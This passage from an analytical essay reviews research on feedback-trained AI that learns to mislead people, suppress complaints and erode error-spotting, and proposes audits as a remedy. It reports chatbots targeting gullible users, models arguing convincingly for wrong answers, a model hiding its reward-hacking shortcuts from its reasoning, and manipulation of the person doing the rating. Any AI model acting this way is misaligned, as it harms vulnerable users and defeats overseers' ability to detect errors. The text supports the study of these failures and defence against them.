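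When just 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot still learned to encourage their habits while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because treating all users the same way would have lost good ratings from one group or the other.

The chatbot could learn which users to target even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up, half of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the only other difference between the two groups was their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red and to behave properly with those who liked blue. Removing sensitive information from a system's records may therefore give little protection, because the system can use an apparently irrelevant detail instead.

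In another version, the two groups sent identical opening messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded such behaviour and in 20% of conversations with those who did not. With less information, the chatbot targeted users less precisely, but it also behaved harmfully towards some who would otherwise have had good advice.

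Targeting on this scale is hard to spot in overall figures. If 2% of users get harmful answers, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations will find two on average, and has about a 13% chance of finding none. If the inspector does find two, they could easily pass for ordinary mistakes.

### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

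They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the chatbot's training data. They tested four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from the borderline conversations that got through.

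The booking result is the most troubling. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the researchers had in effect trained it to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to recognize than a false confirmation, because a remark about the weather looks harmless unless the reader knows why the chatbot made it.

Standard safety tests missed much of this. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original chatbot. When only 2% of users had been gullible, the difference in scores disappeared. Extra safety training improved the chatbots' test scores but barely changed how they treated vulnerable users.

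These tests probably failed because they lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour. Checking the chatbot's conversations with the kinds of users it had trained on worked better, at least where the harm was blatant. Usually only the developer has those conversations, so a regulator or outside researcher could not easily run the same check.

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write private notes before each reply. In these notes, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It often considered there whether to manipulate users for their supposed benefit, but did not mention this in its replies. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so the notes cannot prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But someone who read them would have been more likely to notice the problem than someone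 who saw only the replies.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted models' wrong answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

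The rewards used in training imitated human approval. For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model that predicted people's judgements of such arguments and another that predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They knew from a pilot study that evaluators usually tried a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

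The table shows how evaluators' approval changed after training. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
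| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. If evaluators had complained about every wrong answer they did not accept, such complaints would have fallen by 41%, 44% and 26% respectively, even though every error remained.

The reading models got better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made its error easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up.

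The programming model's errors became harder to find. Its faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed those. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its layout was clear enough for people to see where it went wrong.

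The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become lazier.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training, but rewarded a reading model only for the right answer and a programming model only for a program that passed every test. In a check on 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than they had after training on approval. This suggests that the approval-based reward, rather than training in general, had led people to accept wrong answers more often.

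People's approval rose only slightly or fell, although the answers had improved. The reward did not improve the reading model's explanations, so evaluators were often unsure whether to believe it. An organisation that judged the models by approval would therefore have preferred the ones trained to convince people. An accurate system with poor explanations could also draw complaints about correct decisions.

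### The challenge to Wen and colleagues

These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and that these bugs may explain much of what the study found. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.

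Micah Carroll was also one of the two lead authors on the study of simulated users, so people on both sides of this dispute worry about the problem. Chandna and colleagues say they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The evaluators' judgements still show that even people who are trying to be accurate can accept wrong answers much more often when a model presents them differently. But the study is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers. The same bugs may also have affected the comparison with training on correctness. Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, so one of the others might still hold up.

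Later papers do not settle the question. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) contrasts the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness, but both figures come from Wen and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how biases in people's preferences can pass into a model's behaviour.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds new measurements of a model trained on feedback. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the researchers describe as a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as in the second version of Ben's conversation. These results are evidence that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together,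 but they do not show how many people believed something false as a result.

### Google's training accident

A penalty can also hide errors from a system's own developers. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model lost reward for discussing a shortcut.

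Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working.

The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. This is a rough estimate, because features of a solution are an indirect sign of a shortcut.

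In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so it does not show that Google's released models behave this way. Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

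The accident resembles complaint suppression because the penalty applied to reporting a problem as well as to the problem itself. It was apparently easier for the system to learn not to mention a shortcut than not to take it.

However, Google's case involved no affected person who might complain, and the model did not persuade anyone. It stopped disclosing its own conduct, like an employee who no longer writes down mistakes. The accident is evidence that training can remove a warning sign without correcting the fault it reveals, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to mislead the people who might object to its decisions.

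### From simulated ratings to real appeals

The conditions in these studies are quite different from those at a benefits agency that trains its software on appeals. Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose situations where they expected problems. The booking tool failed every time. In the action-advice tests, users who did something harmful then enjoyed it, which the researchers call unrealistic. So the study cannot show how often real chatbots behave like this.

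The researchers reply that only a few users need to reward harmful behaviour for a chatbot to learn to target them. Very likely, at least 2% of real people sometimes give a good rating to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. The reply is weaker for the booking assistant, where the behaviour depended on most users disliking bad news, though that is also plausible. Williams and colleagues also cited the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study as support for their findings, but criticism of that study's code has made this support much weaker.

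Both studies used small models that are now old. Williams and colleagues repeated their work with Google's Gemma-2 models and found the same kinds of harm, including in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion. A more capable model should be better at recognising a vulnerable user and at writing a convincing excuse. It may also have better safety training, so these results do not show which effect would be stronger in a current model.

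Ratings are also faster than formal appeals. A thumbs-down takes a second and arrives at once, while Noon's appeals took about four months. Slow, scarce feedback makes training harder, although a large organisation might have enough of it. KFF's figures imply that patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. To persuade people not to object, a system also needs a way to influence them, such as writing the refusal letters.

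Reviewers examine appeals, so a developer could penalise a system only for appeals that succeed. The system would then gain nothing by discouraging Ana, whose appeal would have failed, but it would still gain by misleading Ben, because his justified appeal cannot succeed if he never files it.

Nobody appears to have documented a deployed decision system that learned from appeals data to hide its errors or talk people out of appealing. The closest cases are chatbots trained on user feedback, such as the flattering version of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think this training could have contributed in one case, but nobody has shown that it did. Companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable users, which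 would make such cases more likely whatever the training method.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because agencies and insurers rarely publish how they train their software, and people who have accepted a false explanation do not report it.

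## How persuasive AI can weaken people's ability to recognise errors

Ben, the disabled applicant in the previous section, dropped a good appeal because a chatbot told him that all his earnings counted. The agency therefore received one fewer justified complaint. But suppose Ben also came away believing that the agency's sums are always right. When it underpays him the following year, he puts the letter away without reading the figures, and nobody needs to talk him out of appealing.

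Ben has now lost part of his capacity to complain, meaning his ability to recognise a wrong decision and his willingness to say so. Erosion is a lasting fall in this capacity. In the complaint formula, erosion lowers n (noticing errors) or b (thinking them worth contesting) for every later decision, perhaps including decisions by other organisations. In the worked example, a permanent fall in n from 50% to 40% would remove 100 justified complaints a year, even without further conversations.

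A weaker ability to recognise errors also makes the adviser test from the previous section less reliable. Someone who has come to believe that officials always know best might drop a good appeal even after reviewing the full record with an independent adviser.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about persuasive AI and complaints rests on five premises:

1. Correcting decisions through complaints requires people who can recognise errors and will say so.
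2. An AI system can change that ability and that willingness.
3. A system scored on complaints gains by weakening them.
4. Greater persuasive skill makes weakening them cheaper relative to fixing errors.
5. The complaint record does not show the loss.

If all five premises are true, training a persuasive system to reduce complaints will tend to make the people who would otherwise correct it less able to recognise its errors, while the organisation sees only that complaints are falling. But some of the premises are better supported than others, and the fourth may be false as stated.

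### Grievances that never form

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that power can prevent people from having grievances. He distinguished three dimensions of power. For example, a council that wants a new road can win the vote on it, keep the road off the agenda so that opponents never get a vote, or shape what residents believe and want so that nobody opposes the road. A long appeal form resembles control of the agenda, since people still have a grievance but cannot get a hearing. Erosion belongs to the third dimension because it keeps people from recognising that they have a grievance.

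Philosophers and economists use the related term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people shrink to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides, without anyone persuading him, that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were probably worse off medically, but a health service guided by complaints would have directed its care to the widowers.

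Critics of Lukes ask how an outsider can know that a contented person is mistaken. The political scientist James Scott also objected, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), that powerless people often see injustice well but keep quiet in front of the powerful. Fear would then lower f, the chance that someone files a complaint, without impairing their judgement. The Chinese petitioners who travelled to Beijing could certainly still recognise a wrong.

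Both objections are strong in disputes about what people should want, but weaker for factual errors. Whether Ben qualifies depends on a rule and some arithmetic, so an outsider can say he is mistaken without overruling his values.

### Whether a few alert people are enough

The most serious objection to the first premise is that errors can be corrected without everyone being alert to them. One well-informed complainant can expose a faulty formula that affects thousands of people. Marie Noon had a lawyer, and journalists and members of parliament took up the HMRC suspensions. An applicant can also show a refusal letter to a friend, or paste it into a different company's chatbot, which may correctly state the earnings rule that the agency's chatbot got wrong. AI could therefore make people better at spotting errors.

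But someone who believes the refusal was correct has little reason to call a lawyer or ask a second chatbot. A few alert people protect others mainly from errors that repeat. If an agency loses one applicant's payslip, that applicant may be the only person outside the agency who could notice. The first premise is therefore more convincing for one-off mistakes than for systematic ones.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

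To see whether people learn to distrust an unreliable AI, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool. (It falls.)

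In the first three experiments, participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. With some participants, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and with others, in none. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

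The table shows how many people switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback, chatbot always right before | Feedback, chatbot always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had answered correctly and confidently | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

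The first row combines two experiments with a total of 251 students, and the chatbot's fifth answer was true for about half of the students. The second row comes from a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random. In that experiment, the chatbot's fifth answer was always false, and participants had been 95% sure of the right answer on average.

Feedback made a large difference in both rows. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did the chatbot no measurable harm. The gap between the 48% and the 38% could easily be due to chance, since only 97 people were in these two groups.

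The 67% is less reassuring than it may seem, because these people gave up a correct answer. They had learned from feedback that the chatbot was reliable, and their trust made a false answer more convincing. If an agency's chatbot explains most refusals correctly, it could be especially good at talking people out of objecting to the rest.

People without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting these claims did not make the group with the always-wrong chatbot more sceptical in the fifth conversation. They seem to have doubted individual answers without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

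Someone refused a benefit is usually more like the participants who received no feedback, since the main way to learn that a refusal was wrong is to appeal and win. A person who accepts a false explanation does not appeal, so they never get the result that might have taught them to question the next one. Fewer appeals could therefore make people less sceptical, which would reduce appeals further. This loop is an inference from the experiments, which did not involve complaints.

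Jones and colleagues also found that people were poor at working out why the chatbot was wrong. Even with feedback, those who had used the always-wrong chatbot thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although it had been instructed to mislead them. This matters for blaming, the stage between noticing a harm and making a claim.

The participants in these three experiments were American students, mostly in their early twenties, who were not rewarded for accuracy. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. All five conversations took place in one session, and the researchers measured people's answers immediately afterwards. They did not test whether people became worse at answering questions on their own. The experiments are therefore evidence of misplaced trust, which can lower n, but not of a lasting loss of ability.

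### How much confidence protects people

People who were sure of their answers were harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot's record could not reveal whether it was right. Among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the chatbots were about equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. Among those who were 90% confident, the chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when they argued for the truth.

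This is good news for someone like Ana, who could check the savings limit against her own bank statement, but it helps Ben less because he had never heard of the rule on earnings. Participants also gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

Self-reported expertise did not seem to protect people, though those who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

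### False beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in ordinary use by having an AI model rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely establish all this from a transcript, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

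Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% on health and fewer than 1% on software development.

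The chatbot most often flattered users by agreeing with what they already thought, and many users asked it to. It rarely invented the false belief itself. In some conversations it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not find the cause. Chatbots may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people left ratings about those and the troubling conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

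These figures are rough. The AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues say they measure outcomes, not people's capacities. Someone may come away with a false belief about a neighbour and still be able to spot a mistake in a tax bill.

### AI against human persuaders

Chatbots are now better than skilled people at changing opinions in writing. The largest comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), recruited 6,923 people for nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade the person to accept a position on a British policy issue. The table shows how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

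| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

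The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This weakens complaints as a check on errors, because people cannot contest a false explanation that they do not recognise as false.

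However, when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation of about 14 minutes apparently doesn't change people much in the long run, though repeated conversations might. The participants were also paid volunteers talking about policy, where changing one's mind isn't necessarily a mistake.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found much less cause for concern. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Texts by GPT-4 moved opinions no more than neutral texts did. The researchers also trained a small open model to be persuasive. Training it on examples of persuasive arguments helped, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Naveed and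 Fain also found no clear effect of their chatbot personas on opinions.

The studies may disagree because they used different formats. Participants in Dalmiere and colleagues' study read a fixed text and could not argue with it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used live conversation with stronger models. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a chatbot that only stated its answer persuaded people 17% of the time, compared with 42% for one that could discuss it. A refusal letter may therefore change far fewer minds than a chatbot that answers questions about the letter.

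An explanation doesn't have to be especially persuasive to increase people's trust in wrong decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not make people more accurate. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction, while extremely persuasive explanations had no clear benefit.

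An exploratory analysis suggests that the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. That complicates the usual argument that explanations help people contest decisions. But participants were judging other people's grades and incomes, and someone reading an explanation of why their own benefit was refused may be more suspicious.

### When the system can change the judge

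The third premise is that a system scored on complaints gains by weakening people's ability or willingness to complain. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to make this precise. Developers usually treat a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, meaning a rule that assigns a score to whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If a system tries to please people moment by moment, it maximises

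Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action and θₜ is the person's state of mind. (The notation here is slightly simplified.) The action can also change θ for the next step. The system can therefore raise its total by doing what the person wants, or by changing the person into someone who gives higher scores.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, regains them the second time, and is ahead from the third. Over three or more steps, it therefore scores highest by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

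"Satisfy Bob's judgement" therefore has no single meaning. Bob currently wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to like them. Once converted, he would always want to see them, so no course of action is best by both his current and his later judgement.

Ben's case has the same structure. He wants to appeal before talking to the chatbot and is satisfied afterwards, and if the agency surveys him then, he may call the chatbot helpful. But Ana also went from wanting to appeal to being satisfied, and she was right to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence depending on the situation, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish Ana's case from Ben's.

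They compare eight ways to decide which judgement should count, and each has a flaw.

| Judgement that counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
| The person's at the start | The system may resist a sensible change of mind |
| What the person would have thought without the system | The system cannot help the person to think better than that |
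| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Some manipulation pays off immediately |
| One that the designers consider correct | The designers must decide whose values are right |
| Every judgement the person could come to hold, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Doing nothing may again be the only option left |

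Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human ratings similar to the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a good rating by any means that wins the rater over before they give it, including flattery, sounding authoritative and leaving things out.

The problem is less severe for many complaints than in Bob's case, because a decision about savings or earnings can be right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. An agency can measure the accuracy of such decisions directly if it is willing to pay for checks. It has no similar standard for whether its service treats people with respect, so it may have to rely entirely on people's changing judgement.

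### Whether the reward arrives in time

Even if weakening people's ability to recognise errors would reduce complaints, a training process may not reward it, because the benefit comes late. Suppose an agency's chatbot starts telling everyone that a senior expert has double-checked their case. In the first month this annoys people who know better, and the agency gets 60 more complaints than usual. After that people check their letters less carefully, and it gets 10 fewer than usual each month. The total is back to its usual level after seven months and 50 below it after a year. Training on the yearly total would therefore reward the claim, but training that scores each month separately would penalise it at first.

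Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a change in the person is irreversible. If the system's average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the system's best strategy over a long enough period is to change the person.

Developers cannot rely on measuring results over a shorter or longer period to remove the incentive to manipulate people. A short period rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works immediately and disappoints people later. A long period allows slow manipulation but can reveal that disappointment, which is one reason YouTube explored longer periods for its recommendations. Similarly, an agency might find over several years that people who discovered a lie complained more than ever.

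Timing is a strong objection to the idea that current training directly rewards chatbots for eroding people's ability to recognise errors. Most chatbot training scores a reply or a conversation, and an agency would gain nothing when Ben failed to question a different organisation. But training could cause this erosion without rewarding it. The experiments on simulated feedback showed that training can teach a chatbot to mislead people within a single conversation. If many such conversations also make people less inclined to check, the erosion would accumulate.

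### The cost of persuading and of fixing

The fourth premise is that greater persuasive skill makes weakening complaints cheaper relative to fixing errors. But better AI also makes errors cheaper to fix. Invented prices for the agency in the worked example show why both points matter.

The agency gets 5% of decisions wrong, and one in ten of the people wronged complains. To prevent one justified complaint, it has to check about 200 files and correct ten errors. At $15 a file, this costs $3,000. Its chatbot only needs to talk to people who are already thinking of complaining. If a conversation costs 10 cents and one person in 20 gives up as a result, each complaint prevented costs $2.

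Suppose AI improves. The chatbot now persuades one person in five, so preventing a complaint by persuasion costs 50 cents. AI also checks files for 15 cents each, and preventing a complaint by fixing errors costs $30. Fixing used to cost 1,500 times as much as persuading and now costs 60 times as much, so its relative price has fallen and the premise is false here. But persuading is still far cheaper, and a system rewarded only for fewer complaints would still choose it.

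So the argument doesn't depend on the claim about a trend, as long as persuading people remains cheaper than fixing errors. That seems likely for scattered errors, because the agency has to search everyone's files to find them, while the chatbot deals only with people who object. It is less likely for a single fault that affects thousands of people, such as a wrong income formula, which may be cheap to correct once found. There may also be errors that the AI can't fix, however capable it is. For example, it may be unable to discover a disability that nobody recorded, but it can still write a convincing explanation of the refusal.

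Using people to persuade at this scale would be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour. In a fundraising test for Save the Children, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

### Harm that people rate highly

The fifth premise is that the complaint record does not show erosion. The worked example made this point about complaint totals, and the thumbs ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study also support it.

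Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In conversations with signs that harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it wrote that they later regretted. They were above average when people had adopted a false belief. Ratings were therefore low only when people recognised the harm.

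This comparison is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more honest answer. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A reward built on more than raw ratings may therefore remove some of the incentive to give such answers, but this one did not discourage them.

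Such a failure might not stay hidden, because people tend to abandon a measure once its results become absurd. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who used an early computer to find his ideal diet and promised to eat whatever it recommended. When it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, he removed vinegar from the list. It then recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually went back to common sense.

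Dantzig's computer could not persuade him that its result about vinegar was sensible, but a system that explains its own decisions can influence the people who would have to recognise its results as absurd. The comparison is still encouraging for errors with visible consequences. A patient who goes without a scan may get worse whatever the chatbot said, and the patient's doctor will see it. A weakened ability to recognise errors would be hardest to detect when the errors have less obvious effects, as with a benefit that is $12 a week too low.

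### Rewarded erosion and ordinary reliance

People's ability to recognise errors could erode in two ways. Training might reward a system for making people less able or willing to complain. Or people might come to rely on a system that is usually right and stop checking it. This reliance could develop even if the system is honest and isn't scored on complaints, so removing complaints from the reward would not prevent it.

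No study described here has shown that training rewards AI systems for causing a lasting decline in people's ability to recognise errors. The feedback-training experiments come closest, but they used simulated users and covered only single conversations.

The evidence on reliance goes further, but it also doesn't show that chatbots erode people's ability to recognise errors. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which used GPT-5 and American adults, people who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. So people trusted the chatbot a good deal from the start. Sharma and colleagues found users who consulted Claude before almost every decision, and some who said they could not think for themselves. But those people may have struggled with decisions before they used a chatbot.

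To separate the effects of reliance from those of training, researchers could give one group an assistant trained to reduce complaints, a second group one trained to be accurate, and a third group none. After several months, they would take the assistants away and ask everyone to find errors planted in a set of decision letters. If both groups that had assistants found fewer errors than the third, reliance would be the likely cause. If the group whose assistant was trained to reduce complaints found the fewest, that training would have done additional damage.

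## Ways to keep complaints informative

Several remedies could make complaints a better guide to errors, but each has drawbacks, and most still let a system reduce complaints without improving its decisions. The simplest is to check decisions that nobody challenged.

### Random audits

A random audit independently checks decisions picked by chance, whether or not anyone complained about them. In the worked example, the agency received 445 complaints after halving its errors and 440 after people noticed half as many errors, so the totals alone don't show which change occurred. Auditors could find out by checking uncontested decisions, and the table shows what they would find in 1,000 of these.

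| | Share of uncontested decisions that are wrong | Errors auditors expect to find | Range in about 95% of audits | Errors found if auditors miss half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors halved | 2.3% | 23 | 13 to 32 | 11 |
| Noticing halved | 4.8% | 48 | 35 to 61 | 24 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so 1,000 files are enough to tell these cases apart. An audit of 100 files would find about two errors in the first case and five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

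At the earlier price of $15 a file, the larger audit costs $15,000. Detecting smaller improvements requires checking far more files. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 4%, the agency would need to check about 7,400 files before the change and another 7,400 after it, at $111,000 each time.

An audit also measures how well the complaints process works. At the starting point, auditors would find about 45 errors in 1,000 files, which implies about 4,500 uncontested errors in all. The agency received 500 justified complaints, so about 10% of wronged people complained (between 8% and 13%, allowing for chance). If that share drops the following year, people have become less able or less willing to object. To find out which, auditors could ask people whether they had noticed the errors found in their cases.

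Auditors should check approvals as well as refusals, because hardly anyone complains about a wrongful approval. But a small audit may not stop officials from giving in to people who are likely to complain. In Prendergast's model, an official who is right 80% of the time gives in unless the supervisor checks at least 22.5% of uncontested approvals, and an audit of 1,000 files covers only 1% of the agency's decisions.

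That figure assumes the same penalty whether an error is found by audit or through a complaint. A developer training software can set different penalties. If an error found by audit counts 22.5 times as much as one found through a complaint, checking 1% of grants is enough. The training would be noisier, because a few files would have a large effect on it. The same scheme would be hard to justify for human officials, because some would be punished 22 times as severely as others only because their files were randomly chosen for audit.

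### Whether auditors recognise errors

Audits work only if auditors can recognise errors and the system has not persuaded them too. If auditors miss half of the errors after people have stopped noticing them, they will find about 24, as the last column of the table shows, and the agency will seem to have halved its errors.

This could easily happen if auditors rely on the system's own explanations. An auditor who reads the chatbot's message to Ben will see a limit of $1,500, an income of $2,400 and correct arithmetic. It is safer to start from the rules and the original evidence, and to contact the claimant, since the file may be as incomplete as Marie Noon's was.

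The agency can also test its auditors by planting files with known errors. If they catch 40 out of 50, it can multiply the number of real errors they find by 1.25. This correction will be too small if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when the system is good at justifying its mistakes.

AI auditors would be much cheaper, but they may miss the same errors as the system they check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two revised answers, only one of which had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed a user's remark to fix it. An AI auditor may therefore be least reliable on the errors that complaints are good at revealing.

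A system that can identify which files auditors will check could handle those files more carefully than the rest. To prevent this, the agency should draw the sample after the decisions are final. It should also draw extra files from groups that rarely complain. If a system mistreats only 2% of people, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, too few for auditors to learn much about how it treats them.

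### Separating the complaint channel

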